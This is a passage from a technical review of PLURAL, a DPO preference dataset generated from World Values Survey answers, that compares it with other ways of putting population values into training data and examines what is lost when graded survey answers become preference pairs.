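The paper doesn't specify how often to draw a new model, so anyone rebuilding the pipeline would also have to decide that. Using the same model to expand both responses in a pair would be safest. If Mistral wrote the preferred response and DeepSeek the dispreferred one, the two would differ in style as well as in values. Drawing models at random would keep either style from being consistently preferred, but the style difference would still add noise to every mixed pair.

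Temperature controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words. At each step the model gives every candidate token $j$ a score $z_j$, and the probability of choosing it is

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_m e^{z_m/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Say that three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 these become 78%, 20% and 2%, and as the temperature approaches zero the model always picks the first. Agarwal and colleagues set it to 1.0 to get more variety in style. That is a moderate choice, since 1.0 leaves the model's own probabilities as they are. It does prevent two respondents with the same profile and the same answers from automatically receiving the same five scenarios, which would happen at zero if they also drew the same generator.

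All the triplets are in English. If the Brazilian triplets were in Portuguese and the Japanese ones in Japanese, the countries could be told apart by language alone, and it would be hard to tell whether a trained model had learned a country's values or just its way of writing. Using only English also fits the earlier finding by Agarwal and colleagues that models can be fluent in a regional language while still reflecting American values.

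Writing the triplets in English adds a second translation. According to the fieldwork table from GESIS, English was among the interview languages in only five of PLURAL's 20 countries: Canada, Iceland, New Zealand, the United States and Zimbabwe. In the other 15, people answered a translated questionnaire, and the generator then wrote in English for people who had answered in languages such as Hindi, Czech or Kyrgyz. Most of them would presumably talk to a chatbot in their own language. The paper reports no test of whether a model trained on English triplets would show the same values when someone writes to it in, for example, Portuguese.

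### The strike, from survey item to finished pair

The triplet about the Brazilian factory worker illustrates these steps with a real case. The Brazilian interviews took place in person and in Portuguese, and GESIS dates them to May and June 2018. In the World Values Survey's master questionnaire, the interviewer hands the respondent a card listing four forms of political action: signing a petition, joining in boycotts, attending peaceful demonstrations and joining strikes. For each one, the respondent says whether they have done it, might do it or "would never under any circumstances do it".

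Agarwal and colleagues print the woman's profile but not her answers. Since the preferred response tells the worker not to join, the woman most likely said she would never join a strike. The Stage 1 call would have contained her profile, that answer, and probably her answers about petitions, boycotts and demonstrations.

The resulting prompt follows the instructions closely. It is in the first person, asks for advice, describes a specific situation, and leaves out the survey question and answer options. But nothing in it identifies the speaker as a Brazilian woman in her fifties. Her profile gives no occupation, but the WVS covers employment and type of work, so a rebuilt pipeline could pass those answers to the generator wherever the joint file has them. That would at least stop the generator from inferring people's jobs from their schooling.

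The strike in the prompt is "unofficial". That word is not in the master questionnaire's item, but the IHSN catalogue lists the same question in the Bolivian data file as "Joining unofficial strikes". The generator probably received a label like this, although the paper does not show the wording.

The discrepancy goes back to Britain in the early 1970s. Biggs (2015), in *Has protest increased since the 1970s?*, traces the item to Alan Marsh, a doctoral student who was designing a scale of "protest potential". Few people have ever protested, so Marsh also asked respondents whether they would or might. Only 6% had attended a lawful demonstration in the previous ten years, but another 51% said that they would or might attend one. The first version of the scale just mentioned strikes. When respondents in the pilot asked whether that meant official or unofficial strikes, Marsh chose unofficial,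 because such strikes had come to typify unorthodox political action in Britain. The government had just removed their legal protection. The EVS then adopted the item, and the WVS extended its use to more than seventy countries.

Biggs explains that an unofficial strike is one that breaks union rules and agreed procedures. Whether a strike is official does not determine whether it is legal. Marsh's item thus measured how far people were prepared to go rather than whether they morally approved.

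The extra word "unofficial" can make the triplet misrepresent the woman's answer. If interviewers in Brazil asked about strikes in general, as in the master questionnaire, then she refused to join any strike. A prompt about an unofficial strike is still consistent with that. But the preferred response mainly objects that the strike lacks union backing and legal protection, which suggests that a strike with both might be acceptable, an exception her answer doesn't contain. The mismatch would be worse for someone who said they *might* join a strike, since that person could well support official strikes and reject unofficial ones.

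Every reason the finished preferred response gives for not joining the strike, from dismissal to the stress of a confrontation, is a risk to the worker. The response does appeal to job security and a stable family life, which can be called values. But the instruction was to write a strong argument grounded in values, and this argument depends largely on facts about employment law that the survey did not ask about. If Brazilian law protected the strikers from dismissal, most of the argument would no longer apply, but the woman's answer would still be "never". Someone who opposes strikes out of loyalty to an employer, or because strikes harm other people, would find little of their own reasoning in the response.

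Varying the reasons as well as the scenarios could reduce this problem. The Stage 1 prompt specifies five diverse scenarios but not five different reasons for the same stance. If one triplet appealed to job security, another to loyalty and a third to respect for agreed procedures, they would mainly have the stance in common, and the trained model would be less likely to associate it with any single reason.

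Stage 2 introduces another oddity. The preferred response bases its advice on "the position you've shared", but the worker only described a worry and asked what to do. The Stage 2 model receives the question and a position to maintain in the same message, and it evidently treated that position as the user's own. Similarly, the dispreferred response in the rice-farming triplet opens by telling the farmer "You're right to hold steady", although he asked whether to hold steady or switch.

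A chatbot that learned this habit would tell people what they think before advising them to act on it. DPO may not teach it much, because the same Stage 2 prompt produces both the preferred and dispreferred responses, and DPO doesn't reinforce a habit that is equally common in both. Training a model to imitate the preferred responses would teach it directly. In either case, a simple fix is to add a sentence to the Stage 2 prompt telling the model not to mention the position, then search the responses for phrases that slipped through.

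The preferred response is also longer in both examples, at about 375 words to 280 for the factory worker and roughly 350 to 170 for the rice farmer. The Stage 2 prompt does not set a length, and two examples are weak evidence, since chance would make the preferred response longer in both a quarter of the time. But if the pattern held across the dataset, DPO training could reduce the loss just by making the model's responses longer. The paper does not compare lengths, but anyone with the data could do so in a few minutes and then remove the pairs that differ too much.

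### How many triplets, and from which countries?

The design fixes the number of triplets. A hundred respondents, 41 question groups and five triplets per group give

$$100 \times 41 \times 5 = 20{,}500$$

triplets per country, and 20 countries give 410,000. Agarwal and colleagues report about 500,000, which is 22% more. They repeat the figure on the paper's page at Hugging Face, the website that hosts the dataset, but neither the paper nor that page gives an exact count or explains the difference.

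Six triplets per call instead of five would give close to the reported total, at 492,000, but the training sets look too small for that. Agarwal and colleagues trained models on five countries, with between 17,400 examples (Japan) and 18,884 (Malaysia) for each. They had set aside 5% of the data for validation, so the totals before the split ranged from about 18,300 to 19,900. These are slightly below 20,500, the total expected if every call returned five triplets, so a few may have gone missing. Six per call would have given 24,600 per country, and a fifth or more would have had to go missing. Perhaps someone rounded 410,000 to the nearest half-million. Until there is an explanation, 410,000 is the better figure to plan with, and people who use the data should count the rows.

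The five countries' totals fall short of 20,500, and missing answers seem a likelier cause than the length filter. Before training, Agarwal and colleagues removed prompts of more than 512 tokens, but the prompts they print are much shorter, so this filter probably removed few. The surveys have codes for "don't know" and "no answer" (in Bolivia, IHSN counts 20 such cases among 2,067 respondents on the strike item), and the Stage 1 prompt has no instruction for handling them. If a person skipped a whole question group, the generator has nothing to convert. Japan, where people filled in the questionnaire at home and returned it by post, has the lowest total of the five, which fits this explanation.

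Agarwal and colleagues chose the 20 countries from the 92 in two steps, so the 20 are not a random sample. They started with the five they had chosen for their tests: Brazil, India, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They then added 15 using the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which groups countries by their answers in these surveys. Each time, they drew one country from the group with the fewest chosen so far, breaking ties at random.

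| Cultural group | Chosen for the tests | Drawn afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| West and South Asia | India, Malaysia | None |
| African-Islamic | Zimbabwe | Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan |
| Latin America | Brazil | Venezuela |
| Confucian | Japan | China |
| Protestant Europe | None | Sweden, Germany, Iceland |
| Orthodox Europe | None | Russia, North Macedonia, Bosnia and Herzegovina |
| Catholic Europe | None | Portugal, Czechia |
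| English-speaking | None | United States, Canada, New Zealand |

This procedure gives each group two or three countries, regardless of population. Iceland contributes as many respondents as India, which is harmless when each country has its own adapter but would matter for a single model trained on the whole dataset.

The draw represented the African-Islamic group worst. Two of its three countries are in Central Asia and the third is Zimbabwe, so the sample has no Arab country and only one from Africa. According to the GESIS country list, the joint file also includes Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Morocco, Ethiopia, Kenya and Nigeria, so the gap arose by chance in the draw and further runs of the pipeline could fill it. At 45,100 calls per country, adding those seven would take about 316,000 calls, roughly a third of the number used for the first 20.

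## How else can a population's values be put into training data?

PLURAL uses a language model to write the situation, the advice and the reasons. Other researchers rely less on a model by training directly on survey answers or by asking people to choose between responses. Training on survey answers avoids invented reasons, but the resulting data don't resemble a conversation. Asking people to choose costs far more, and it works only if the responses differ in ways that let people choose based on their values.

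### Training on the survey itself

The simplest method uses the questionnaire as the training text. *CultureLLM* (2024) took a sample of WVS questions with each culture's answers, generated reworded versions of the questions, and left the answers unchanged. It then trained a separate model for each culture, such as Arabic and Turkish. Because the method invents no scenarios or arguments, it cannot attribute the wrong reasons to anyone. But each answer represents a culture's average opinion, and the training text contains only survey questions and answers.

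*From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained this way behaves differently outside the survey. It used the same method to train an adapter for each of ten cultures, defined by language and region. The Arabic adapter learned from Iraqi and Jordanian answers, and the Spanish one from Argentine and Mexican answers. Each adapter then classified texts from all ten cultures, mostly for whether they were offensive or hateful. If the training had taught each adapter its own culture's values, the Korean adapter, for example, should have classified Korean texts more accurately than the others did.

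Their cultural distinctiveness score measures how close the adapters came to that ideal. Let $M_{ij}$ be the F1 score (a common measure of classification accuracy) of culture $i$'s adapter on culture $j$'s texts. The score for $n$ cultures is

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M_{ii}}{\max_j M_{ji}}$$

Each fraction compares an adapter's result on its own culture's texts with the best result that any adapter achieved on them. A score of 1 means that every adapter achieved or tied for the best result on its own culture's texts.

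With survey data alone, the instruction-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.76. The appendix lists the results for each pair of cultures, and some are surprising given the average. The Spanish adapter came first on eight of the ten tests, including the Arabic, German and Turkish ones. On Arabic texts, the Arabic adapter's score was only 42% of the Spanish adapter's. Only the Spanish and Chinese adapters came first on the tests for their own cultures.

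Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that survey data can homogenize cultural norms. Their score doesn't quite show that, because ten identical adapters would tie on every test and get a perfect score of 1. A low score means that adapters were outperformed on their own cultures' tests, which can happen because another adapter is better at classification. That seems to be what happened with the Spanish adapter. The tests are also a loose measure of values, since the Arabic, Chinese and Turkish ones include spam detection.

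Other results support the weaker conclusion that survey training taught the model little about each culture. Llama gave unusable answers to 21% of the classification questions before training and 11% afterwards, yet its average F1 fell from 30.0% to 28.0%. A single adapter trained on all ten cultures' answers reached 34.6% and beat the home adapters on nine of the ten tests, so more data evidently helped more than data from the right country. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), which also uses WVS data, likewise concludes that survey fine-tuning erases variance between cultures.

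### Adding stories about norms

Adilazuarda and colleagues next added two kinds of text to the survey data. One was Wikipedia articles about each culture. The other was NormAd, a collection of social norms with short stories that apply them. In a British example, Elena texts her friend Tom before visiting and takes care not to overstay, and the question is whether her behaviour is socially acceptable. The distinctiveness scores for three instruction-tuned models were:

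| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey only | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Survey and NormAd | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

NormAd raised the score for every model, but only Llama improved by much. The gains of 0.02 for Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen could easily be chance, since the training runs used one fixed random seed. Wikipedia lowered the score for both. Average classification accuracy, measured by F1, also improved substantially only for Llama, rising from 29.6% to 40.9% when NormAd was added, while Gemma's rose by less than a point and Qwen's fell slightly.

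Even Llama's improvement only partly reflects greater distinctiveness. In the appendix tables, the average adapter's relative score on other cultures' texts also rose, from about 0.72 to 0.80. Its advantage on its own culture's texts therefore grew from 0.04 to 0.08, much less than the headline rise of 0.13. The number of adapters that ranked first on their own culture's texts fell from two to one.

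The effect on factual knowledge is harder to interpret. Adilazuarda and colleagues measured this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects such as mathematics and biology. Survey training lowered the instruction-tuned Llama's average from 45.4% to 42.8%. The base version, which has had no training in following instructions, fell from 35.1% to 33.6%, but the scores of its individual adapters ranged from 19.7% for Turkish to 48.7% for Bengali. Adding NormAd to the survey data raised the instruction-tuned Llama to 50.4%, above its score with no cultural training. Gemma rose from 45.3% to 55.2%, and Qwen stayed at about 68%.

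Stories about manners can't have taught Llama biology, so the exam scores probably reflected how well each adapter handled multiple-choice questions. Training on NormAd alone cut Llama's score to 19.6%, but 72% of the answers were not in a usable form, which supports the same explanation. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (Nie, Mai and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the same exam fell only from 68.4% to 67.1% after a different kind of survey training. The risk of losing factual knowledge therefore looks small.

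The NormAd result gives some support to PLURAL's idea of replacing survey questions with concrete situations. But NormAd also added information about etiquette that the survey doesn't contain, so the stories may have helped because of that information rather than the story format. Separating the two effects would require rewriting the same survey answers as stories and comparing the results.

### Can survey ratings change a model's judgments?

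Nie and colleagues found a clearer effect outside the survey, although they did not use a population's answers. They wrote 594 statements expressing the ten values in Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as achievement, security and benevolence, and had each model rate them from 1 to 6. They then changed the ratings to 1 for statements about one value, kept the model's own ratings for the other nine, and trained the model on the edited ratings. They worded each question several ways, which brought the training set to 16,000 examples.

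The main test used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. In one post, the writer has just got out of debt and refuses to lend a struggling friend a large sum. A model that gives less weight to security should be more likely to judge the writer at fault. Nie and colleagues measured how much probability moved from the verdict that favours the value to the opposite one. On their scale, a shift of 9 percentage points directly from one verdict to the other counts as a gain of 18.

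| Model | Training on ratings | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 5.08 | 1.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.58 | −3.59 |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.50 | 0.29 |

DPO on the same statements did much worse. This matters for PLURAL, which relies on DPO, but the pairs were very different from PLURAL's. Each one paired a statement endorsing a value with a generated statement opposing it, and neither gave advice about a situation. The comparison shows that a model can learn through DPO to prefer one value statement to another without changing its verdicts on actual disputes. It does not show that DPO on pairs of advice would fail in the same way.

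The wording of the statements also mattered. Training against conformity did not shift any of the three models' verdicts in the expected direction. Nie and colleagues noticed that most of the conformity statements were about restraint, such as following rules and respecting authority. When they rewrote the statements to describe what a person actively does, all three gains became positive but stayed small (between 2.0 and 3.6). Rewriting statements about self-direction, benevolence and universalism in terms of restraint weakened their effect. This fits Agarwal and colleagues' advice that a response should preferably say what to do, not just what to avoid.

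The most likely reason survey training carried over here, but did so little for Adilazuarda and colleagues, is the size of the change. Setting every rating for a value to the bottom of the scale is a far bigger change than replacing one country's averages with another's. Real countries often differ by a fraction of a point, and their differences run in several directions at once.

### Fitting the spread of answers

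An average also hides disagreement. If half a country strongly agrees with a statement and half strongly disagrees, the average is the midpoint, which nobody chose. Two methods from 2025 avoid this by training models on the share of people who gave each answer.

*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) uses the probabilities that a model gives to the first token of its reply. The model sees a country and a multiple-choice question, and its probability for each option serves as a prediction of the share of people who chose it. Training minimizes

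$$\sum_{c,q} d\big(p_{cq},\; \hat{p}_\theta(\cdot \mid c,q)\big)$$

where $p_{cq}$ is the actual distribution of answers to question $q$ in country $c$, $\hat{p}_\theta$ is the model's prediction, and $d$ measures how far apart they are. If 40% of Brazilians chose the first option, training pushes its probability towards 0.4. This improved predictions for seven models, including predictions for countries and questions they had not seen in training. Yet even the best predictions had systematic errors, and the paper advises against using language models to simulate survey results at present.

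*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) applies the idea to groups within a population. Its dataset, SubPOP, is 6.5 times larger than earlier ones of its kind. Training on it reduced the Wasserstein distance between predicted and human answers by 32–46% compared with the best alternatives. For answers on an ordered scale with $K$ steps, that distance is

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left| \hat{F}(k) - F(k) \right|$$

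where $F(k)$ is the share of people who chose step $k$ or lower, and $\hat{F}(k)$ is the predicted share. In the divided country above, a model that put everybody at the midpoint of a five-step scale would get the average exactly right, but $W$ would be 2, because everyone would have to move two steps to match the real answers.

These methods leave almost nothing for a model to invent, and they preserve the disagreements within a country. But they do not record which answers came from the same person. And the fact that 60% of people would never join a strike is not enough for a chatbot to work out what to say to a worker who has been asked to join one.

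### Statements about one person

*Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) keeps each person's answers together and rewrites 253 WVS questions as 929 first-person statements. For example, the answer "very secure" to a question about safety becomes "I feel very secure these days." The resulting dataset, IndieValueCatalog, describes 93,279 people with about 242 such statements each. The statements are readable but add hardly anything to the original answers.

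Jiang and colleagues used them to test whether models can infer a person's remaining values from the ones they know. A model read up to 200 statements by one respondent and then chose that person's answers to 39 other questions. In the easier version of the test, which merged similar answers, the results were:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o, given nothing about the person | 54.8% |
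| GPT-4o, given demographics only | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, given 200 statements | 63.5% |
| The world's most common answer | 65.0% |
| The most common answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the statements | 74.7% |

Given 200 facts about a person's values, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, chose the person's exact answer 35.6% of the time, while always guessing the world's most common answer was right 48.7% of the time. Comparing respondents with one another gave much better predictions, so the facts were informative, but GPT-4o did not use them well.

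A PLURAL generator must make a similar inference to get from a few survey codes to a position on a strike or a drought. PLURAL's generators are newer and may well be better at this, and their task is easier in one respect because they receive the answers most relevant to the scenario. But fluent text isn't evidence that a model has inferred the respondent's views correctly.

Demographic facts were a weak substitute for values. On their own they did about as well as 50 value statements, and adding them to the statements improved GPT-4o's accuracy only slightly. This suggests that PLURAL could easily be improved by giving the generator a few dozen of the respondent's other answers, written as statements. The generator would then rely less on guesses from age and schooling.

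### Keeping only the groups that agree

*DVMap* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) has a model predict a person's answer to a survey question from demographics alone. Each profile has 11 fields, including income, occupation and religion. In the paper's analysis, those three fields predicted some values much better than country did. PLURAL's profiles contain none of the three.

People with the same profile may still disagree, so Zhu and colleagues measured the disagreement with Shannon entropy,

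$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of a group that gave answer $k$. Entropy is zero only when everyone in the group gave the same answer. Whenever it was above zero, they discarded the group's answers to that question. The final set has 56,152 examples from ten countries and 16 questions. A model trains on them by reasoning about a profile and earning a reward when it reaches the recorded answer.

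The filter removed about 9% of the samples, and the paper describes the remaining data as "high-consensus". But only about 33% of the samples shared a profile with another one. The other two thirds presumably had unique profiles, so the filter kept them without comparing them to anyone else's answer.

The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 got 44.3% of test answers right without this training. Training with the majority answer for divided groups raised this to 46.5%, and discarding the divided groups raised it to 47.9%. The advantage of discarding them is small and may be partly because the test examples came from the same filtered collection. This filter may also be a poor choice for a chatbot meant to reflect a whole population, because it removes the cases where similar people disagree and so makes the country look more predictable than it is.

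### Synthetic answers to a different question

Of these alternatives, *MVPBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) has the format closest to PLURAL's. It began with 1,500 participants in PRISM, a project in which people compared chatbot responses and rated how much they cared about qualities such as creativity, factuality and safety in a chatbot. GPT-4o used these ratings and what the participants had written to generate questions, each with one answer that suited the person and one that deliberately did not. Three questions for each of 8,007 preference records gave 24,020 examples.

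These are effectively preference triplets, but the "values" in them are mostly what participants want from the product. Someone who wants creative and fluent answers may hold any view on divorce or obedience. The dataset therefore can't replace one built from a values survey, even though its participants came from 75 countries.

The training results are a warning for PLURAL, however. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 favoured the preferred answer more strongly than the reference model did in 99.6% of test pairs, which is close to what the DPO loss directly rewards. When the model wrote its own answers, only 26.6% were similar enough in meaning to the preferred answer to count as a match, up from 5.9% before training. The matching rule was strict, and a good answer can differ from the reference. Even so, near-perfect separation of synthetic pairs is weak evidence of what a model will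 write, because almost any model can learn to tell two answers apart if the generator makes them different enough.

### Asking people to choose

In PRISM and Community Alignment, people read several responses to a prompt and pick the one they prefer, so no model has to infer their choice from a questionnaire. But a model still generates the responses, which limits what the choices can reveal.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to explain why ordinary preference data miss differences in values. A user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." A religious person might want a response that mentions faith, while another person might want one that simply says healing takes time. If all the responses offered are secular, the religious person will pick one for its warmth or length, and the data won't show the preference for faith.

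The researchers first checked how much people's preferences vary. YouGov recruited nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in all. For each everyday prompt, participants chose among an ordinary Llama response and three responses the researchers had prepared, two expressing opposite values and one balanced. Most prompts concerned the two dimensions of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which run from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression.

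People in every country were spread widely across both dimensions. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their answers fell in the secular and self-expressive corner. Only 41% of the human scores were at least as secular and self-expressive as the lowest model scores. GPT-4o placed the models' answers on these dimensions, and its placements matched the researchers' labels 80–91% of the time, so judging errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

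Drawing more responses from the same model helps less than one might expect. If a model gives a traditional response with probability $q$, the chance that four independent draws include at least one is

$$1-(1-q)^4$$

With $q$ at 4%, this is only 15%, the average that Zhang and colleagues measured for traditional values. Raising the temperature doesn't reliably help either, because it makes the choice of *words* more random, and a model can word the same secular advice in many ways.

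They use negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of response makes a second of that kind less likely. To do this, they ask one model to write all four responses together, much as PLURAL does with its five scenarios, and tell it to "represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%. At a constant $q$ of 4%, independent sampling would need about 23 draws to reach 60%. For survival values, the share rose from 30% to 53%. The models could evidently express these values already, but rarely did so by default.

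Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the extra variety helps training. They kept PRISM's prompts and compared three sets of responses: independent samples from one Llama model, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from the same Llama model. A GPT-4o judge picked the response that better expressed a given value, and the researchers trained two Llama models on its choices, using several methods, including DPO. Models trained on negatively correlated samples expressed the value better than the original models about 70–90% of the time, compared with about half the time, which is close to chance, for those trained on independent samples. Because the same judge chose the training labels and scored the results, the experiment shows which responses make a value learnable, but not whether people would like the outcome.

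PLURAL's triplets also have contrast by design, but no respondent ever confirms that the generator put the right response on the right side.

Community Alignment combines negatively correlated sampling with real choices. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid evaluators in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. PRISM has 27,172 comparisons, of which 1% are not in English. Evaluators also explained their choices in 44% of the Community Alignment comparisons, and values surveys almost never record such explanations. At least ten evaluators judged each of 2,582 prompts, so one can see how people disagree about the same responses.

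Its reach is much narrower than the surveys'. It has no data from Zimbabwe or Japan, and a subset of 2,215 evaluators is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity but not on education or region, so Zhang and colleagues avoid calling it representative. Evaluators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, which is a rough guide to the cost of covering the 92 countries in the joint survey file.

| Approach | Taken from people | Resulting training data | What it preserves |
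|---|---|---|---|
| *CultureLLM* | A culture's average answers | Reworded survey questions with those answers | The average position |
| Distribution fitting | Shares giving each answer | Survey questions with target probabilities | Disagreement within a population |
| Jiang and colleagues | One person's full set of answers | First-person statements | The combination of views in one person |
| Zhu and colleagues | Answers that no one with the same profile contradicts | Profile, survey question and answer | Links between demographics and uncontested answers |
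| Liang and colleagues | Ratings of chatbot qualities | Generated questions with opposing answers | Wishes about how a chatbot should respond |
| Zhang and colleagues | Choices among four responses | Prompts with chosen and rejected responses | The person's actual choice |
| PLURAL | One person's answers to a question group | Generated scenarios with opposing responses | The side the answers support, if the generator interprets them correctly |

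## What is lost when graded answers become pairs?

Even if the generator never misread an answer or attributed the wrong reasons to a respondent, its triplets would contain less information than the survey. A survey answer can be strong, weak or neutral, but a triplet records only that one response is better than another.

### How strongly people feel

Four hypothetical respondents rate divorce 1, 5, 6 and 10 on the justifiability scale. The scale has an even number of steps, so its middle falls between 5 and 6. If the generator splits it there, ratings of 1 and 5 both produce advice against divorce, and ratings of 6 and 10 both produce advice in favour. The respondents who chose 5 and 6 nearly agree but end up on opposite sides, and the 6 can no longer be told apart from the 10.

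The wording of the preferred response could preserve some of the difference between a 6 and a 10, if it were cautious for the 6 and enthusiastic for the 10. But under the Stage 1 prompt, the generator must argue strongly and avoid sounding neutral. Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 triplets by hand and found that 98% matched the direction of the respondent's answers, but this check would not show whether a lukewarm survey answer had become a passionate response.

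The scenarios could also reflect the strength of an answer. For someone who answers 3, the five triplets could range from a dull marriage to a violent one, with the preferred side changing at some point in between. But the generator would have to guess that point, because the survey doesn't record which cases the respondent would treat as exceptions.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm can always find the best model from comparisons alone. Suppose two models differ on two prompts, and each gives the better response to one of them. Two people may agree about which response is better for each prompt but want different models because they disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparisons are identical, so an algorithm that uses only comparisons must choose the same model for both people and will be wrong for one of them. Similarly, a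 respondent who rates abortion 10 and fare-dodging 6 could produce the same triplets as one who rates abortion 6 and fare-dodging 10.

Training does make such trade-offs. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples through a DPO run, the loss on 27% of them ended higher than it began. They propose asking people how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Training then minimizes

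$$(\beta\Delta_\theta - w)^2$$

where $w$ is the stated payment and $\Delta_\theta$ is, as before, how far the preferred response has gained on the other. In 401 small tests, people chose between two models that differed on three prompts. The payment method picked the model they wanted 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for DPO. In full training on about 25,000 comparisons, the two methods produced the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When each comparison counted in proportion to the payment, the gap widened to 56.7% against 52.8%. DPO did better on matters of style.

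People took roughly 6–10% longer to state a payment than to just choose. Surveys already have grades, so using them as margins would take respondents no extra time, but it would require assumptions about the scale, because a 5 on a rating scale is not five times a 1 in the way that five dollars is five times one dollar. Response styles would also matter more. If the margin were the distance from 5.5, a person who habitually ticks 1 or 10 would get nine times the margin of one who stays at 5 or 6, even if both felt the same.

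Still, there is some evidence that grades help. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, had 1,095 Americans and Germans rate chatbot responses, then trained seven models with DPO on the toxicity ratings. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, compared with 0.225 for three-point ratings and 0.198 for binary ratings. The three-point version kept neutral answers, which the binary version left out, and it closed more than half of the gap between binary and five-point ratings. So the neutral answers may have mattered more than the difference between "agree" and "strongly agree". Lower toxicity also doesn't necessarily mean that a model matches the raters' views better.

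*When Less Is More* (2025) argues that binary feedback can recover a ranking better than graded comparisons can. A project that only needs to know which positions a country favours may therefore lose little by using pairs instead of grades.

### Neutral answers

How the generator handles neutral answers can reverse the apparent majority. The item on whether men should have more right to scarce jobs includes the option "neither agree nor disagree". In a hypothetical country, 40% of respondents agree, 30% choose this midpoint and 30% disagree. If the generator drops the neutral answers, 57% of the remaining triplets favour men. If it treats them as mild disagreement, 60% of the triplets oppose favouring men.

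A pair could mark a balanced response as preferred over a partisan one. This would fit respondents who are torn, but not those who have never thought about the question, and the Stage 1 prompt rules out balanced responses anyway. A "don't know" answer gives even less indication of which response to prefer. Dropping these answers is probably best, although that will bias the data if the people who give them differ from everyone else.

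Another possibility is to write the two partisan responses and label them a tie. Ordinary DPO needs a clear winner, so developers often throw ties away. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) replaces Bradley-Terry with two older models that give ties a probability of their own. In one of them, by Rao and Kupper, a response has to win by a margin $\alpha$, and

$$\Pr(\text{tie}) = 1 - \sigma(d-\alpha) - \sigma(-d-\alpha)$$

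where $d$ is the difference between the two scores. With $\alpha$ at 1 and equal scores, the chance of a tie is 46%, and each response has a 27% chance of winning. In tests on translation and summarization, adding ties to these variants did not lower performance, whereas adding them to ordinary DPO did. It also kept the trained model closer to the reference model. *TODO* (2024), which adds ties in a similar way, reports better results than DPO across its evaluations.

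Tie labels keep the model close to the reference model, which is usually desirable but can be a problem here. A tie label means that neither response should become more likely relative to the other than it was before training. If the model already favours one side nine to one, training on answers from a country where everyone chose the midpoint would leave it at nine to one.

### Views the respondent rejected, and values they never ranked

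Suppose a survey question asks whether men make better political leaders, and a respondent chooses "agree" from four possible answers. Under the Stage 1 prompt, the generator must argue for the "unselected answer(s)", which could mean "disagree", "disagree strongly" or "agree strongly". Using "disagree" for the dispreferred response pushes the model towards the traditional view, while using "agree strongly" pushes it away from that view, even though both triplets are faithful to the respondent's answer.

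List questions leave even more choice about which answers to pair. A person who ticks five of the eleven qualities for children leaves six unticked, which gives 30 possible contrasts from which to build five triplets.

One could instead write a response for each of the four options and train on a ranking. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that its method extends to ranked lists. But a person who answers "agree" hasn't said whether their second choice would be "agree strongly" or "disagree", so the order of the other three options would be invented. The answer supports only three comparisons, between the chosen option and each of the others. Using all three would be more faithful to the answer than using one, but it would require four responses per scenario instead of two.

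Importance ratings create a similar problem. Someone who calls both family and work "very important" has not ranked them, but the generator has to rank them when a scenario requires choosing between a promotion and caring for an ill parent.

Suppose that, of 100 respondents, 25 rate family above work, 5 rate work above family, and 70 rate both "very important". Family wins 95 to 5 if the generator settles every tie in favour of family, but work wins 75 to 25 if it settles them in favour of work. The survey supports only the 25 to 5 split, because the other 70 people's answers don't show which of the two they value more.

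The simplest remedy is to write scenarios only about conflicts between values that the respondent rated differently, such as family against leisure for someone who rated leisure lower. This would leave fewer triplets, and most of those lost would come from people who call everything important. The remaining data would overrepresent people who use the whole scale.

### Pooling people who disagree

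So far each loss has concerned one person's answers. Training on a whole country's triplets adds another, which is easiest to see when everyone judges the same two responses. Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer A to B. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, write the DPO loss in terms of such shares. For a single prompt it comes to

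$$\mathcal{L}(\Delta) = -p\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is now how far A has gained on B since training began:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}$$

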